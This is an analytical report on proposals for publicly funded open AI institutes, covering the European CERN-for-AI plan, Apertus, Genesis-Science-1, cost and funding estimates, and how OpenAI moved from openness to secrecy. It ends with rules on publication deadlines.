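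Chatham House, a British international-affairs institute, examines the idea of a safety research centre that could produce tests, auditing tools and datasets for finding harmful biases. Companies may have little reason to pay for this work themselves. The centre would need its own computers and access to companies' best models and the data behind them. Leading companies have promised to open their models to selected researchers, but Chatham House is unsure how much those promises mean without laws to back them. A safety centre could therefore publish a lot of useful work and still know less about training than Ai2 does.

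### A €30–35 billion European laboratory

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has drawn up a detailed plan for a frontier model centre. Its 2024 report, *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, argues that the European Union should spend €30–35 billion on the centre over three years. They think Europe has good researchers but too few chips. The eight supercomputers in the EU's EuroHPC network had about 32,000 AI chips in total, while Microsoft reportedly aimed to have 1.8 million by the end of 2024.

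Most of the money would go on equipment. In the central estimate of €31.5 billion, 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips would cost €13 billion, the connections between them €5 billion, and buildings and cooling €6.5 billion. Staff would cost €4.5 billion, enough to pay 3,000 people an average of €500,000 a year for three years. Energy and other running costs make up the rest. The chips would sit on no more than five sites, because chips that train a model together have to exchange data very quickly.

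Juijn and colleagues thought this would make the laboratory's computing competitive with the leading companies' by 2026. They wanted it to run three to ten programmes on neglected ways of making AI trustworthy, such as building systems with mathematically proven limits on what they can do. They did not want it to copy the leading companies, which can draw on years of secret methods. But it could also train large models like those on the market, partly to give its researchers experience of big projects.

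The EU and its member governments could pool their money or borrow it jointly, as they did during the Covid-19 pandemic. Companies could contribute too, once the laboratory had screened them. They would bring data and experienced staff as well as money, but Juijn and colleagues warn that some might push the laboratory to put faster development ahead of trustworthiness.

### What the laboratory would publish

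The laboratory would divide its work into two security tiers. The lower tier would keep out amateurs and most opportunistic hackers. The upper tier would have to withstand criminal gangs, disloyal employees and, in some respects, routine operations by the most capable state hackers.

| Output | Who would get it |
|---|---|
| Most research, such as work on what happens inside models | The public or partner organisations |
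| Datasets | Academics across Europe |
| Models below set danger thresholds | The public, possibly under a licence |
| Models above those thresholds | Outside users only through a controlled service |
| Training methods behind the most dangerous models, and sensitive security work | Approved staff, and governments that meet strict security requirements |

Juijn and colleagues treat new training methods in the upper tier as secrets to protect, like the weights. If the laboratory built a frontier model, it would therefore probably keep much of the training method secret. Universities would gain a great deal from the rest of its research, but they might still not learn how to build the most capable models.

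In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki suggest that the countries and companies that paid for the laboratory receive dividends from its commercial models and access to its datasets and research. This is closer to the sharing among members at SEMATECH than to publication. Members who expect dividends would also have a reason to oppose releasing a valuable model, because the laboratory could not easily charge for it afterwards.

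### Programme directors with a free hand

The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, a 2025 follow-up, explains how the laboratory might work. The design borrows from ARPA, the American defence research agency, which gave its programme directors unusual freedom to decide whom to fund. Britain and Germany have since set up similar agencies.

A research programme would go through these steps:

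1. A prospective director proposes a programme, then spends three months refining and defending the plan.
2. The laboratory's leaders approve it and assign it to a security tier.
3. The director either funds teams at universities and companies across Europe or leads a team inside the laboratory. Sensitive work would almost always stay inside.
4. Outside reviewers check progress at agreed milestones.
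5. The programme ends after five to seven years. The laboratory then usually releases the main results openly or licenses them to companies.

Directors would choose the projects within their programmes, while the fixed term would stop a programme from continuing indefinitely.

The think tank expects most programmes to fail, and considers that acceptable if perhaps one in ten meets its goal. The failures could be useful to other researchers, since companies rarely publish theirs. To discourage secrecy, the laboratory would publish progress reports and could end a programme that hid information without a clear security reason. It would also reserve at least a quarter of its computing and staff spending for fundamental research, so that quick commercial projects could not take over.

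A board of political representatives from the member countries would control the laboratory's strategy, with advice from two independent expert boards. Companies could advise but would have no vote. The laboratory's leaders would make the day-to-day decisions, partly to stop governments from steering money towards their own industries. Britain, Switzerland and Canada could join the EU countries as founding members.

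The laboratory would at first release its models openly. It would license the weights of models too dangerous for open release to approved companies in return for funding. For still more dangerous models, it would keep the weights and sell access through its own service, which the Centre for Future Generations thinks could bring in more than the research programmes cost. The laboratory could therefore earn more by judging a model too dangerous to release openly. The expert boards might resist that temptation, but representatives of countries that could share the revenue would make the final decision.

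The think tank prefers to set up the proposed institution as a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that can take both public and private money and sell what it develops. A treaty like CERN's would take too long to negotiate. EuroHPC, a Joint Undertaking, began operating ten months after the Commission proposed it.

### RAISE and its critics

The European Commission announced the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) in 2025 and launched a pilot that November. RAISE is a virtual institute that coordinates funding, computing, data and researchers at existing institutions, and it has no central laboratory.

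The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*, written before RAISE launched, proposed a more ambitious version. RAISE would be independent of the Commission, employ its own researchers in a central hub, and be the main user of the public share of the Gigafactories' computing power. The response also suggested letting drug companies give RAISE private data on molecules in return for early access to the resulting models. The German research ministry promised companies similar access during the Human Genome Project, which nearly got Germany excluded from the project.

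Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens say the Commission is "playing with words" and has set up nothing that resembles CERN. They are the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories that wants a CERN for AI, so they are hardly neutral. They credit CERN's success to six features:

- a treaty between governments
- independence from companies and individual governments, protected by purely public funding
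- a council with both a scientific and a political delegate from each country
- large, stable, long-term funding
- a single place that concentrates people, money and equipment
- visiting scientists who take what they learn back to their home institutions

Hoos and Irgens do not name RAISE, but it does not meet their requirements, because it is a virtual institute with no treaty or central laboratory. The Centre for Future Generations' plan does not meet them either, because it skips a treaty to save time and accepts money from companies. A treaty would, however, make it harder for a later government to cut the budget or change the rules.

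The list does not include a duty to publish, even though CERN's treaty contains one, so a European laboratory could have all six features and still keep its training recipes secret. The visiting scientists might help most, because they would also take practical know-how home.

### Apertus and OpenEuroLLM

Switzerland has built a fully open model with public money. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. They trained it on the centre's Alps supercomputer, using about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

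The Swiss team released Apertus's weights, training code, intermediate checkpoints and data-preparation scripts. It also excluded text from websites that had asked AI companies not to collect it, including text collected before the request. According to the team's technical report, Apertus came close to the best fully open models of the time on multilingual tests. It was not a frontier model, but it shows that public institutions can train a fairly large model and publish nearly everything about it without a new international organisation.

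Somebody still has to run a model after it is published. According to Tan and colleagues, the main provider of Apertus is the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit that uses donated computing power from several countries to offer free access.

OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, is trying to build fully open models on a larger scale. It recently gained access to more than 10 million chip-hours on four public supercomputers. That is over seven times what Ai2 used to train its largest Olmo 3 model, although the chips are not all equally fast. So far the consortium has released mostly small models for comparison. Tan and colleagues, one of whom receives funding from the project, call the models' quality "unremarkable" compared with leading open-weight models.

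Those small models are little evidence of what the consortium can do with its new computing power. But Europe did spread money too thinly across its earlier projects. Several countries trained models for their own languages, and none had enough computing power for a frontier model. Juijn and colleagues make the same complaint about a language-model programme that planned to divide less than €100 million among 16 countries.

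### Genesis-Science-1: a government and a company

In July 2026 the US Department of Energy and Arcee AI, an American developer of open-weight models, announced Genesis-Science-1, a model for scientific research. Arcee is doing most of the work of building it. The model is part of the Genesis Mission, a government programme that aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The department runs 17 national laboratories, which have large collections of scientific data and some of the country's most powerful computers.

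Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) describes how the partners will divide the work. Arcee will find the computing power, train the model and build the software around it. Scientists at the national laboratories will supply data, choose realistic tasks and judge the results.

The model will train in simulated workplaces that contain the code, data, tools and records of a research project, including its failures. It might have to modernise an old program or work out why a simulation went wrong. To succeed, it must take a project from plan to report and leave a record that another scientist can check.

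These workplaces could be more useful to other researchers than the model, because open laboratories lack public tasks for post-training and few organisations have as much material for making them as the national laboratories. In *About Genesis-Science-1*, the U.S. Department of Energy promises to release the model's weights, a technical report, and some public material from the workplaces and demonstrations. It does not promise the training data, code or checkpoints. Outside contributors also propose their own terms of use, so some of the best tasks may stay private. If the department releases only what it has promised, Genesis-Science-1 will be open-weight but not fully open.

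Arcee's staff will do the training, so they will also gain most of the practical know-how. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) says selected contributors will work with the researchers who build the model, so some of that know-how may reach other institutions.

Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) reported in July that the company had secured the computing power. On 7 August the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) opened a wider programme for open scientific models and invited others to contribute, with new deadlines expected every three months. FedScoop reported that Genesis-Science-1 was still under development at that point. The first contributors had until 14 September to deliver their post-training tasks.

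In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Genesis Mission director Darío Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the wider mission.

### The argument for public AI

Tan and colleagues argue that governments should support open AI in the way they support roads and libraries. Several of them belong to a group called the Public AI Network. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

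1. A useful model needs expensive computing power, data and staff, both to train it and to keep it running.
2. Volunteers and most non-profits cannot pay for these, so companies make most of the strongest open models.
3. Companies release models when it suits them, and can stop.
4. Companies also collect what users type and how they react, which helps them improve their next models. Open models run in many separate places, so nobody gathers the same information for them.
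5. Open-source AI will therefore not give everyone lasting access to good models by itself.
6. Public institutions can supply what is missing and answer to the public for how they do it.
7. Governments should therefore fund the whole life of open models, including post-training and everyday use.

Tan and colleagues cite monthly downloads from Hugging Face in January 2026 as evidence that companies dominate. One of Meta's small Llama models had 6 million, EleutherAI's Pythia models had 900,000, and the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 had 170,000. Downloads measure popularity, not value to research, and Llama had been available for much longer than Olmo 3. The non-profit LAION had 14 million monthly downloads for its models that link language and sound, more than the Llama model. Tan and colleagues count this as a success for public support because LAION had trained on public supercomputers.

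User data may become more important as people use AI for longer tasks. When programmers write open-source software with a company's coding agent, the company can learn from how they plan, correct mistakes and decide when the work is good enough, while the open project gets only the finished code. A public service could collect such records with users' permission and share them with researchers, but it would first need many users.

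Meta illustrates how unpredictable companies are. Tan and colleagues cite a report that Meta was moving away from open weights, yet it released its 816-billion-weight model in October 2026. Public funding alone would not solve this problem, because governments also change their minds. Public bodies would need budgets and rules that can survive an election.

Tan and colleagues also care more about access to models than about knowledge of how to make them. A public service that ran open-weight models for free would meet many of their aims without revealing any new training recipe. However, they want public funding to come with conditions, such as auditor access and stored copies of each model version. A government could also require recipients to publish the training recipe.

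### Too slow and too far behind?

Large scientific projects often run late. Chatham House points out that more than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked on CERN's largest accelerator over about a decade. An AI laboratory could grow faster, because it can start with some of its chips and add more later. EuroHPC's quick start suggests the EU can set up a new body in less than a year.

Staffing it may take longer. EU auditors found that EuroHPC had only 36 staff at the end of 2023, after failing to meet its recruitment target. The Centre for Future Generations partly blames EuroHPC's self-imposed hiring restrictions, which a new laboratory could avoid. But it would still have to compete with companies that offer top researchers millions of dollars in shares.

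Juijn and colleagues wanted a laboratory that could compete with AI companies by 2026, but Europe has built nothing on that scale. One week before the follow-up report came out, OpenAI and its partners announced a plan to invest $100 billion in American data centres, about three times the proposed laboratory's budget.

The usual reply is that a public laboratory should not try to win that race and could instead work on methods that companies neglect. Like Ai2, it could also publish recipes that help other researchers even when its models are a year old. This argument is more convincing for a laboratory of modest size than for one that costs €30 billion, since most of that money would go on the chips and data centres needed to keep up.

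Chatham House expects that a safety research centre would not control the most capable models and would depend on companies for information about them. Researchers who left companies to join the centre might also learn less about new risks than those who stayed. The centre could reduce this problem by placing staff inside companies, as METR and others now do at OpenAI, if the companies agreed.

Tan and colleagues accept that public projects can be wasteful and vulnerable to outside interests, but cite successes such as GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope. These examples show that governments can develop important technology, but not how often such projects fail. Tan and colleagues argue more strongly that governments already spend money on AI products and services, and could attach conditions to that money to serve the public better.

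### National rivalry

Governments usually justify these projects by national or regional interests. The Centre for Future Generations wants to make Europe less dependent on American companies, and Arcee's chief executive describes Genesis-Science-1 as part of America's effort to lead in AI. Chatham House doubts that countries could found a worldwide body as easily now as after the Second World War, because most leading laboratories are in the United States and China, which are competing with each other.

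Rival governments may still fund open weights, but they seem less likely to fund the publication of frontier training methods. A government may want people everywhere to use its country's models instead of a competitor's, and free weights are a good way to achieve that. Anyone can then study the models, including people in rival countries. But the government has less reason to publish a training method that would help a rival build something better. The European plan, for example, would give full access to sensitive work only to trusted member countries.

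### A distraction from enforcement?

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI think a new research centre would solve the wrong problem, because governments already know enough to set limits on dangerous AI but lack the will to enforce them. They would prefer an international agreement on what developers must not do, followed by an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes. They think negotiating a large laboratory would take time and political attention away from that agreement.

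Chatham House makes a milder version of this point, warning that technical fixes could distract from regulation and public debate, and that some risks appear only when people use a model in a particular setting.

Tan and colleagues reply that regulation can restrain companies but does little to give other people working models. Governments can both regulate companies and provide models, and a public laboratory might help regulators by training people who understand how developers build them. It would also give regulators expertise independent of the companies they oversee.

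The objection is strong against proposals that offer a research centre as the main protection against dangerous AI, but much weaker against a body set up to publish training methods, because an inspection agency would not publish them. Inspectors might learn a great deal about how companies train their models, but they would normally have to keep it confidential. A law that forced companies to publish their methods would be a closer alternative to a public laboratory, and it could reveal things that no public laboratory has discovered. However, companies would oppose such a law much harder than they would oppose a public laboratory, and it would apply only where the government that passed it could enforce it.

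## What would an open institute cost, and who could pay?

Apertus was trained on a public supercomputer that Switzerland already had, while the European plan has a proposed budget of €30–35 billion. The difference in cost comes mostly from how closely each project is meant to keep up with the leading companies. An open institute could study and improve models that others have released, train fully open models that are somewhat behind the frontier, or try to match the frontier.

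### Studying and improving existing models

Working on a model somebody else has trained is fairly cheap. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists a project that continued training a 70-billion-weight Llama model for use in Southeast Asia. The additional training took about 76,000 chip-hours, or roughly $150,000 at $2 per chip-hour, the rate Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3.

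Small experiments can cost about as much. *LinMix* (2026) describes a method for choosing the mixture of training data. Its developers trained thousands of tiny models to look for good mixtures, then trained 44 larger models, with 1 or 4 billion weights, to test the mixtures they found. The project, including failed jobs, used about 51,000 chip-hours, or $102,000.

Teaching an existing model to reason costs more. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the computing used in each stage of Olmo 3's development. The last stages of post-training for the largest Think model took 97,000 chip-hours, or $193,000. That figure covers only the final runs. Experiments and failed runs used more than 91% of the computing in every post-training stage. If that share held for this model, those last stages cost over $2 million in total.

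At this scale, an institute would spend more on staff than on computing. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an article from a research group that tracks the industry's finances, puts annual pay at about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher and around $1 million for most researchers at frontier companies. A few stars earn over $30 million, about as much as Ai2's OMAI project receives in a year. An institute employing 30 people at an average cost of $300,000 each would spend $9 million a year on staff. Ten studies like *LinMix* and one full post-training effort would bring its annual budget to about $12 million.

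The gap in pay is probably larger than the gap in ability. As the article explains, a small advantage is worth a lot when one person's work reaches a billion users. Companies also can't replace one excellent researcher with two good ones, because they have enough chips for only a limited number of large experiments. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rivals have not run. So an institute that pays less may still hire very capable people, but it will struggle to hire those who know the companies' secrets.

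### Training fully open models

Morrison and colleagues count 8.34 million chip-hours, or $16.7 million, for the whole Olmo 3 family. The final training of the largest model accounts for $2.75 million, about a sixth of the total, and most of the rest went to experiments and failed runs. Ai2 also used 4.9 million hours on slower chips in Frontier, an American government supercomputer, to generate training data. An institute with 100 staff at the same average cost that produced one such family a year would need about $47 million a year, excluding any supercomputer time comparable to Ai2's on Frontier.

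As a rough check, training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost $4.2 million at the same rate of $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final training runs made up 10–23% of research computing costs at three AI companies (*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). At those proportions, the computing to develop a model like gpt-oss would cost $19–44 million.

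Staying closer to the frontier costs far more. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that release open-weight models, had to publish their accounts when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. Epoch AI's collected figures show that MiniMax spent $190 million on staff and research computing in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $255 million in six months. Those rates come to about $250 million and $510 million a year, excluding the cost of serving customers. Z.ai has probably increased its spending since then. Its latest model still trails the best closed models by six or seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

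### Matching the frontier

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is about what the company spent on everything in 2025. Roughly 60% of its computing bill that year went on developing models, and the rest on running them for customers. If the split is still similar, Anthropic now spends about $24 billion a year on computing for development.

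An open institute would need much more than the cost of a single training run, because it would also have to pay for research into what to train. The most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, as Poleg shows in *The price of the frontier*. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing, and only a tenth of that went on final runs.

| Ambition | Estimated cost per year | Endowment needed at a 5% payout |
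|---|---:|---:|
| Study and improve existing models, with 30 staff | $12 million | $240 million |
| Train a family like Olmo 3, with 100 staff | $47 million | $940 million |
| Stay as close to the frontier as MiniMax or Z.ai | $250–510 million | $5–10 billion |
| Build the proposed European laboratory | €10–11.7 billion | €200–233 billion |
| Match Anthropic's computing for development | $24 billion | $480 billion |

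The European figure may be too high for later years, because most of the money in the first three years would go on equipment and buildings. But the laboratory would have to keep replacing its chips.

None of these budgets includes AI agents, which now do a lot of the work at leading companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, 100 researchers at an institute would use $60 million of AI in 250 working days, more than the whole budget for an Olmo-sized programme. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's heaviest users get through about $23,000 a day.

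An institute would probably spend less, since OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models and an institute could run open-weight models on its own chips. But this cost is hard to plan for. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes growth that would make almost any fixed budget look small within a year.

### Is it cheap to stay behind?

Supporters of a modest institute can argue that it doesn't need a leading company's budget, because matching what the leaders can do today will soon cost much less. Chips and software are getting more efficient, and the Marin project's Snowball model beat its predecessor with a tenth of the computing power. An institute that follows the leaders can also skip experiments whose results it already knows.

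The evidence for that last saving is weak. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, so a larger share of their research computing should go to final runs. MiniMax's share fits this, at 23% compared with OpenAI's 10%, but Z.ai's is only 12%. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a video model whose training cost is very uncertain. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, a shortcut that a public institute could hardly take.

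An open institute also has less reason to skip experiments than a company does. If it copied a known method and published the finished model, other researchers would get a model but learn little about why the method works. Much of what Ai2 could teach other researchers through Olmo 3 came from the experiments behind it.

Falling costs also don't keep a follower at a constant distance behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training a frontier model was growing 2.4 times a year. Suppose that this growth continues. Suppose also, using invented figures, that a frontier model now costs $1 billion to train and that the cost of reproducing any given model falls to a third each year. A frontier model from a year ago would have cost $417 million to train then and would cost $139 million to reproduce now.

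| Position | Cost now | Cost in one year | Cost in two years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At the frontier | $1,000 million | $2,400 million | $5,760 million |
| One year behind | $139 million | $333 million | $800 million |
| Two years behind | $19 million | $46 million | $111 million |

Staying a year behind the frontier always costs about a seventh as much as being at it, but that cost grows 2.4-fold each year. An institute with a fixed budget of $139 million would fall about five months further behind every year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the same pattern across the industry, where computing gets cheaper but total spending rises because companies use much more of it.

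Post-training, which Lambert warned about, makes the problem worse. During reward training, Olmo 3's attempts at tasks averaged over 10,000 tokens. Generating these attempts took 87% of the energy used in the last stages of post-training for the largest Think model. Those stages used 17 times as much energy as the equivalent stages for Instruct. The chips that update the weights sat idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for more attempts.

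Even so, Ai2 spent far less on post-training than the leading companies do. The final runs to train the base for its largest model cost about $2.2 million in computing, and post-training for Think added only $0.2 million. Lambert cites estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI use nearly eight times as much computing for post-training as for the first stage of training. At that ratio, Ai2 would have spent about $18 million on post-training. The comparison is rough, because the companies' figures include experiments, but it suggests how much a complete, up-to-date recipe might add to an institute's costs.

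It is therefore realistic for an institute to follow behind companies at low cost if it studies particular questions on small models or accepts falling further behind, but much less so if it promises to publish a complete recipe for the previous year's best model every year.

### Who could pay?

| Source | How stable is it? | What might the payer want? | Does it pay for open AI research now? |
|---|---|---|---|
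| Endowment | Very, but it grows slowly | A guarantee that the institute will keep its purpose | Only indirectly, through endowed foundations |
| Renewable grants | Secure for a few years at a time | Work that fits the funder's programme | Yes |
| Government appropriation | Often long-lasting, but a new government can cut it | National advantage and visible results | Yes |
| Membership fees | Fairly, while members find the work useful | Influence and early access | For shared software; only proposed for large models |
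| Donated compute | Only while it suits the donor | Demand for its chips, or good publicity | Yes |
| Service income | Depends on customers and competitors | A reliable product | Only proposed on a large scale |
| Levy on AI companies | Follows the industry's revenue | A lower rate, or a say in the research | No |

An endowment is a sum that an institute invests, spending only part of the return each year. OMAI's $152 million over five years is $30.4 million a year. An endowment paying out 5% a year would need about $610 million to sustain that budget indefinitely, assuming its investments earn 5% a year above inflation and the budget grows no faster than prices. If the institute's costs rose 3% a year faster than prices, it would need about $1.5 billion ($30.4 million divided by 2%). If costs rose 5% or more a year above inflation, no endowment could cover them indefinitely.

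An endowment is better suited to paying salaries and maintaining datasets than to buying frontier computing. It also matters who controls the money. The Wellcome Trust could increase its support for the Human Genome Project quickly because it had its own endowment, but the genome laboratories did not control that money. Today Ai2 is in a similar position to those laboratories, because its main backer controls the money.

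Donors may hesitate to give such a large sum for good. When Stella Biderman of EleutherAI seeks money from foundations, they ask, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?" OpenAI started as a non-profit and later built a huge business. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) describes donors struggling to stay relevant as costs rise. A grant that ends after a few years gives donors some protection, but it protects the institute less than an endowment would.

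Renewable grants already pay for much of the open research on AI. OMAI is the largest example in Ai2's *NSF OMAI*, and its five years are long enough to build and use a cluster. The National Science Foundation wants something for its money, however. In a statement published by Ai2, its acting head described such investments as "securing U.S. global leadership in science and technology". That aim fits open research as long as officials believe openness helps America. Smaller grants can pay for tests and tools. *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) announced a venture capital firm's third round of grants to small open-source teams, including the makers of two well-known tests of AI models. The firm takes no stake in the teams, although companies it invests in may well benefit from the results.

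A government can fund an institute directly from its budget through an appropriation. CERN's members have paid this way for 70 years, and the public supercomputing centre behind Apertus shows that it can work for AI. The European laboratory would strain this source, because each year it would cost roughly ten times CERN's annual budget, which the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* puts at $1.2 billion. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* compares the laboratory's total cost of €30–35 billion to a third of the budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. But the laboratory would spend its money in three years and Horizon Europe lasts seven, so the laboratory's annual cost would be more than three-quarters of the programme's.

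Membership fees could pay for more than they do now. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* that companies will eventually share the cost of open models, each paying perhaps a tenth or a fiftieth. Fifty companies could have covered the $16.7 million of computing for Olmo 3 by paying $334,000 each, slightly less than the price of a top-tier seat at the Agentic AI Foundation. Lambert expects competitive models to cost $1 billion soon, and at that price each of the fifty would owe $20 million. Members would want a say in the size of the models, or early access to them. Lambert's instinct is that such projects fail, because training a model takes a single team with a clear goal. He expects companies to try anyway, once they depend on open models that nobody else will pay for.

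Donated compute saves an institute its largest bill, but the donor can withdraw it. In the same article, Lambert gives three reasons why Nvidia might stop supporting open models. It could start competing with its biggest customers, lose the profits that pay for the work, or decide to keep its chips for a closed model of its own. Nvidia's support became less certain in November 2026, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. Lambert, in *Interconnects*, called the resignation a major setback for open models in the United States, although he thinks Nvidia still has a financial interest in them. Five-year terms like OMAI's give an institute some protection against such changes, which an informal promise of spare chips does not.

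Service income comes from selling access to models, technical support or certificates. In about 2024, the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, a group that wants an international AI laboratory, proposed raising at least $15 billion from pension funds, governments and other investors. The laboratory would repay them from licences and services and become self-supporting within three or four years. At the time, the group was looking for early investments of $50,000 to $300,000.

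The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai suggest that timetable is optimistic. MiniMax earned $53 million in nine months and spent $314 million, while Z.ai earned $27 million in six months and spent $312 million. Both were growing and chose to spend ahead of their income, but they also had products to sell and no duty to publish their training recipes. An institute would find it harder to charge for a model that anyone could download and run.

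A levy would make AI companies pay a small share of their revenue towards open research. Britain has charged gambling companies a levy since 2025, and part of it pays for research into gambling harm, but no AI institute seems to have an income of this kind. A levy has the advantage that it would grow with the industry. OpenAI's annual revenue rate rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). A levy of 0.1% on that revenue would raise about $40 million a year, more than OMAI receives. Paying for the European laboratory would require a rate of over 25%, or a levy on many more companies.

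## What keeps an institute publishing when others want it to stop?

An institute with plenty of money may still stop publishing if its leaders or funders come to prefer secrecy. The best-known case is OpenAI, which began as a non-profit that promised to share its work and now keeps its most valuable methods secret.

### How OpenAI became secretive

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a research laboratory that would create value for everyone rather than for shareholders. According to the announcement, quoted by Fortune (2015), researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish", and OpenAI would share any patents with the world. The founders did not require researchers to publish, however, and in the certificate of incorporation, the legal document that created OpenAI, they committed only to trying to open-source its technology "when applicable".

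Some of OpenAI's founders doubted from the start that its openness would last. In a January 2016 email, which OpenAI published eight years later, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the laboratory got closer to building advanced AI. He added that sharing was the right strategy in the meantime because it helped with recruitment. Elon Musk, another co-founder and an early donor, agreed in his reply.

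OpenAI said something similar in public in its 2018 charter, a statement of principles. It was still publishing most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The same year, OpenAI deleted a line about openly sharing its "plans and capabilities" from the mission statement in its tax filings, as the programmer Simon Willison found by comparing each year's filings.

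In 2019 OpenAI, a non-profit, set up a "capped-profit" company that could take money from investors. The non-profit controlled the company, whose first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a long technical report with test results and a discussion of risks. But it withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing both competition and safety.

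OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 removed the cap on profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a stake that OpenAI values at about $130 billion, according to Claims Journal (2026). Investors and employees now own almost three-quarters of the company. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its next tax filing.

California's attorney general obtained concessions before the restructuring went ahead, including one that lets a committee of the foundation's board stop a product's release on safety grounds. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned over the restructuring, describes safety and security as the only area where the non-profit kept full control. The foundation can therefore block a release, but it does not seem able to make the company publish its methods.

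Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI's leaders of enriching themselves at the expense of a charity to which he had given $38 million. In May 2026 a nine-person jury took about two hours to decide that he had sued too late. Its verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reported that Musk had three years to bring his main claim, and that the jury found he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021.

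The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Musk announced an appeal, according to the Free Press Journal. Whatever the outcome of the appeal, the case is discouraging for donors who rely on a founding promise. OpenAI changed over several years, and a donor who waits to see where such changes lead may lose the right to object.

### Safety, capital or competition?

OpenAI's defenders can point out that it did not invent its safety argument to protect its sales, because Sutskever's email and the charter both date from before OpenAI had a commercial product. In 2019 it also released GPT-2 in stages over nine months because it was worried about misuse.

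Safety is a weaker explanation for what the GPT-4 report leaves out. Knowing which chips trained GPT-4 would hardly help a criminal, but it would interest a company planning a similar model. OpenAI could reply that helping competitors speeds up a dangerous race. If so, almost anything that helps a competitor is also a safety risk, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company is keeping something secret for safety or for competitive advantage.

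OpenAI's founders announced pledges of $1 billion, but the non-profit received about $130 million in donations and soon needed billions. That need for capital explains why OpenAI took on investors, but it is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI stopped publishing. MiniMax and Z.ai also have investors, and they release their models' weights. Still, investors who paid for a lead over competitors will usually want to keep it.

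Competition best fits the timing of OpenAI's move toward secrecy. OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever told The Verge in March 2023 that competition was a more important reason than safety for withholding GPT-4's details, but that safety would matter more later. Google's DeepMind laboratory also restricted publication once AI products became valuable, and Google was never a non-profit, so the pressure to withhold research evidently did not depend on OpenAI's unusual legal structure.

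These reasons probably reinforced one another. OpenAI needed investors to pay for chips, the investors expected revenue, and the revenue depended partly on staying ahead. The safety argument may have made secrecy easier for the staff to accept. Nobody can tell from the public record how much each reason mattered, so an institute's rules shouldn't depend on judging motives.

### Rules on what to publish and when

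OpenAI could retreat from openness without breaking a clear rule. An institute would find this much harder if its founding document required it to publish and listed what it must release, including code, data, full training recipes and failed experiments. With only a general promise to share research, it could publish a short paper that left out everything useful.

Even a precise duty to publish does little good if the board can delete it or nobody can enforce it. CERN's founders required every member state to agree to amendments. Grant contracts look more reliable for enforcement than lawsuits by donors. The Human Genome Project's funders could stop paying a laboratory that withheld its data, without having to prove in court what the founders had intended.

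The duty also needs a deadline, because an institute could otherwise delay forever and still claim it meant to publish. The Bermuda Principles gave genome laboratories a day to release their sequence data. Checking a claim about training takes longer, so an AI institute might set a maximum embargo of 60 days.

It is better to start the 60 days when the last planned training run ends, which leaves a dated record, than when a paper is ready. Anyone who wants a delay can keep a paper from being ready by asking for another round of edits. When the 60 days end, the paper should be released automatically unless someone stops it. Managers could still get around the limit by putting off the last run or adding more runs to the plan.

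Some results will need to be held back longer, for example if they expose a security flaw that others have not yet fixed. A short, closed list of exceptions prevents managers from inventing new reasons for delay. DeepMind's embargo, by contrast, covered "strategic" papers, and almost any good idea could be called strategic.

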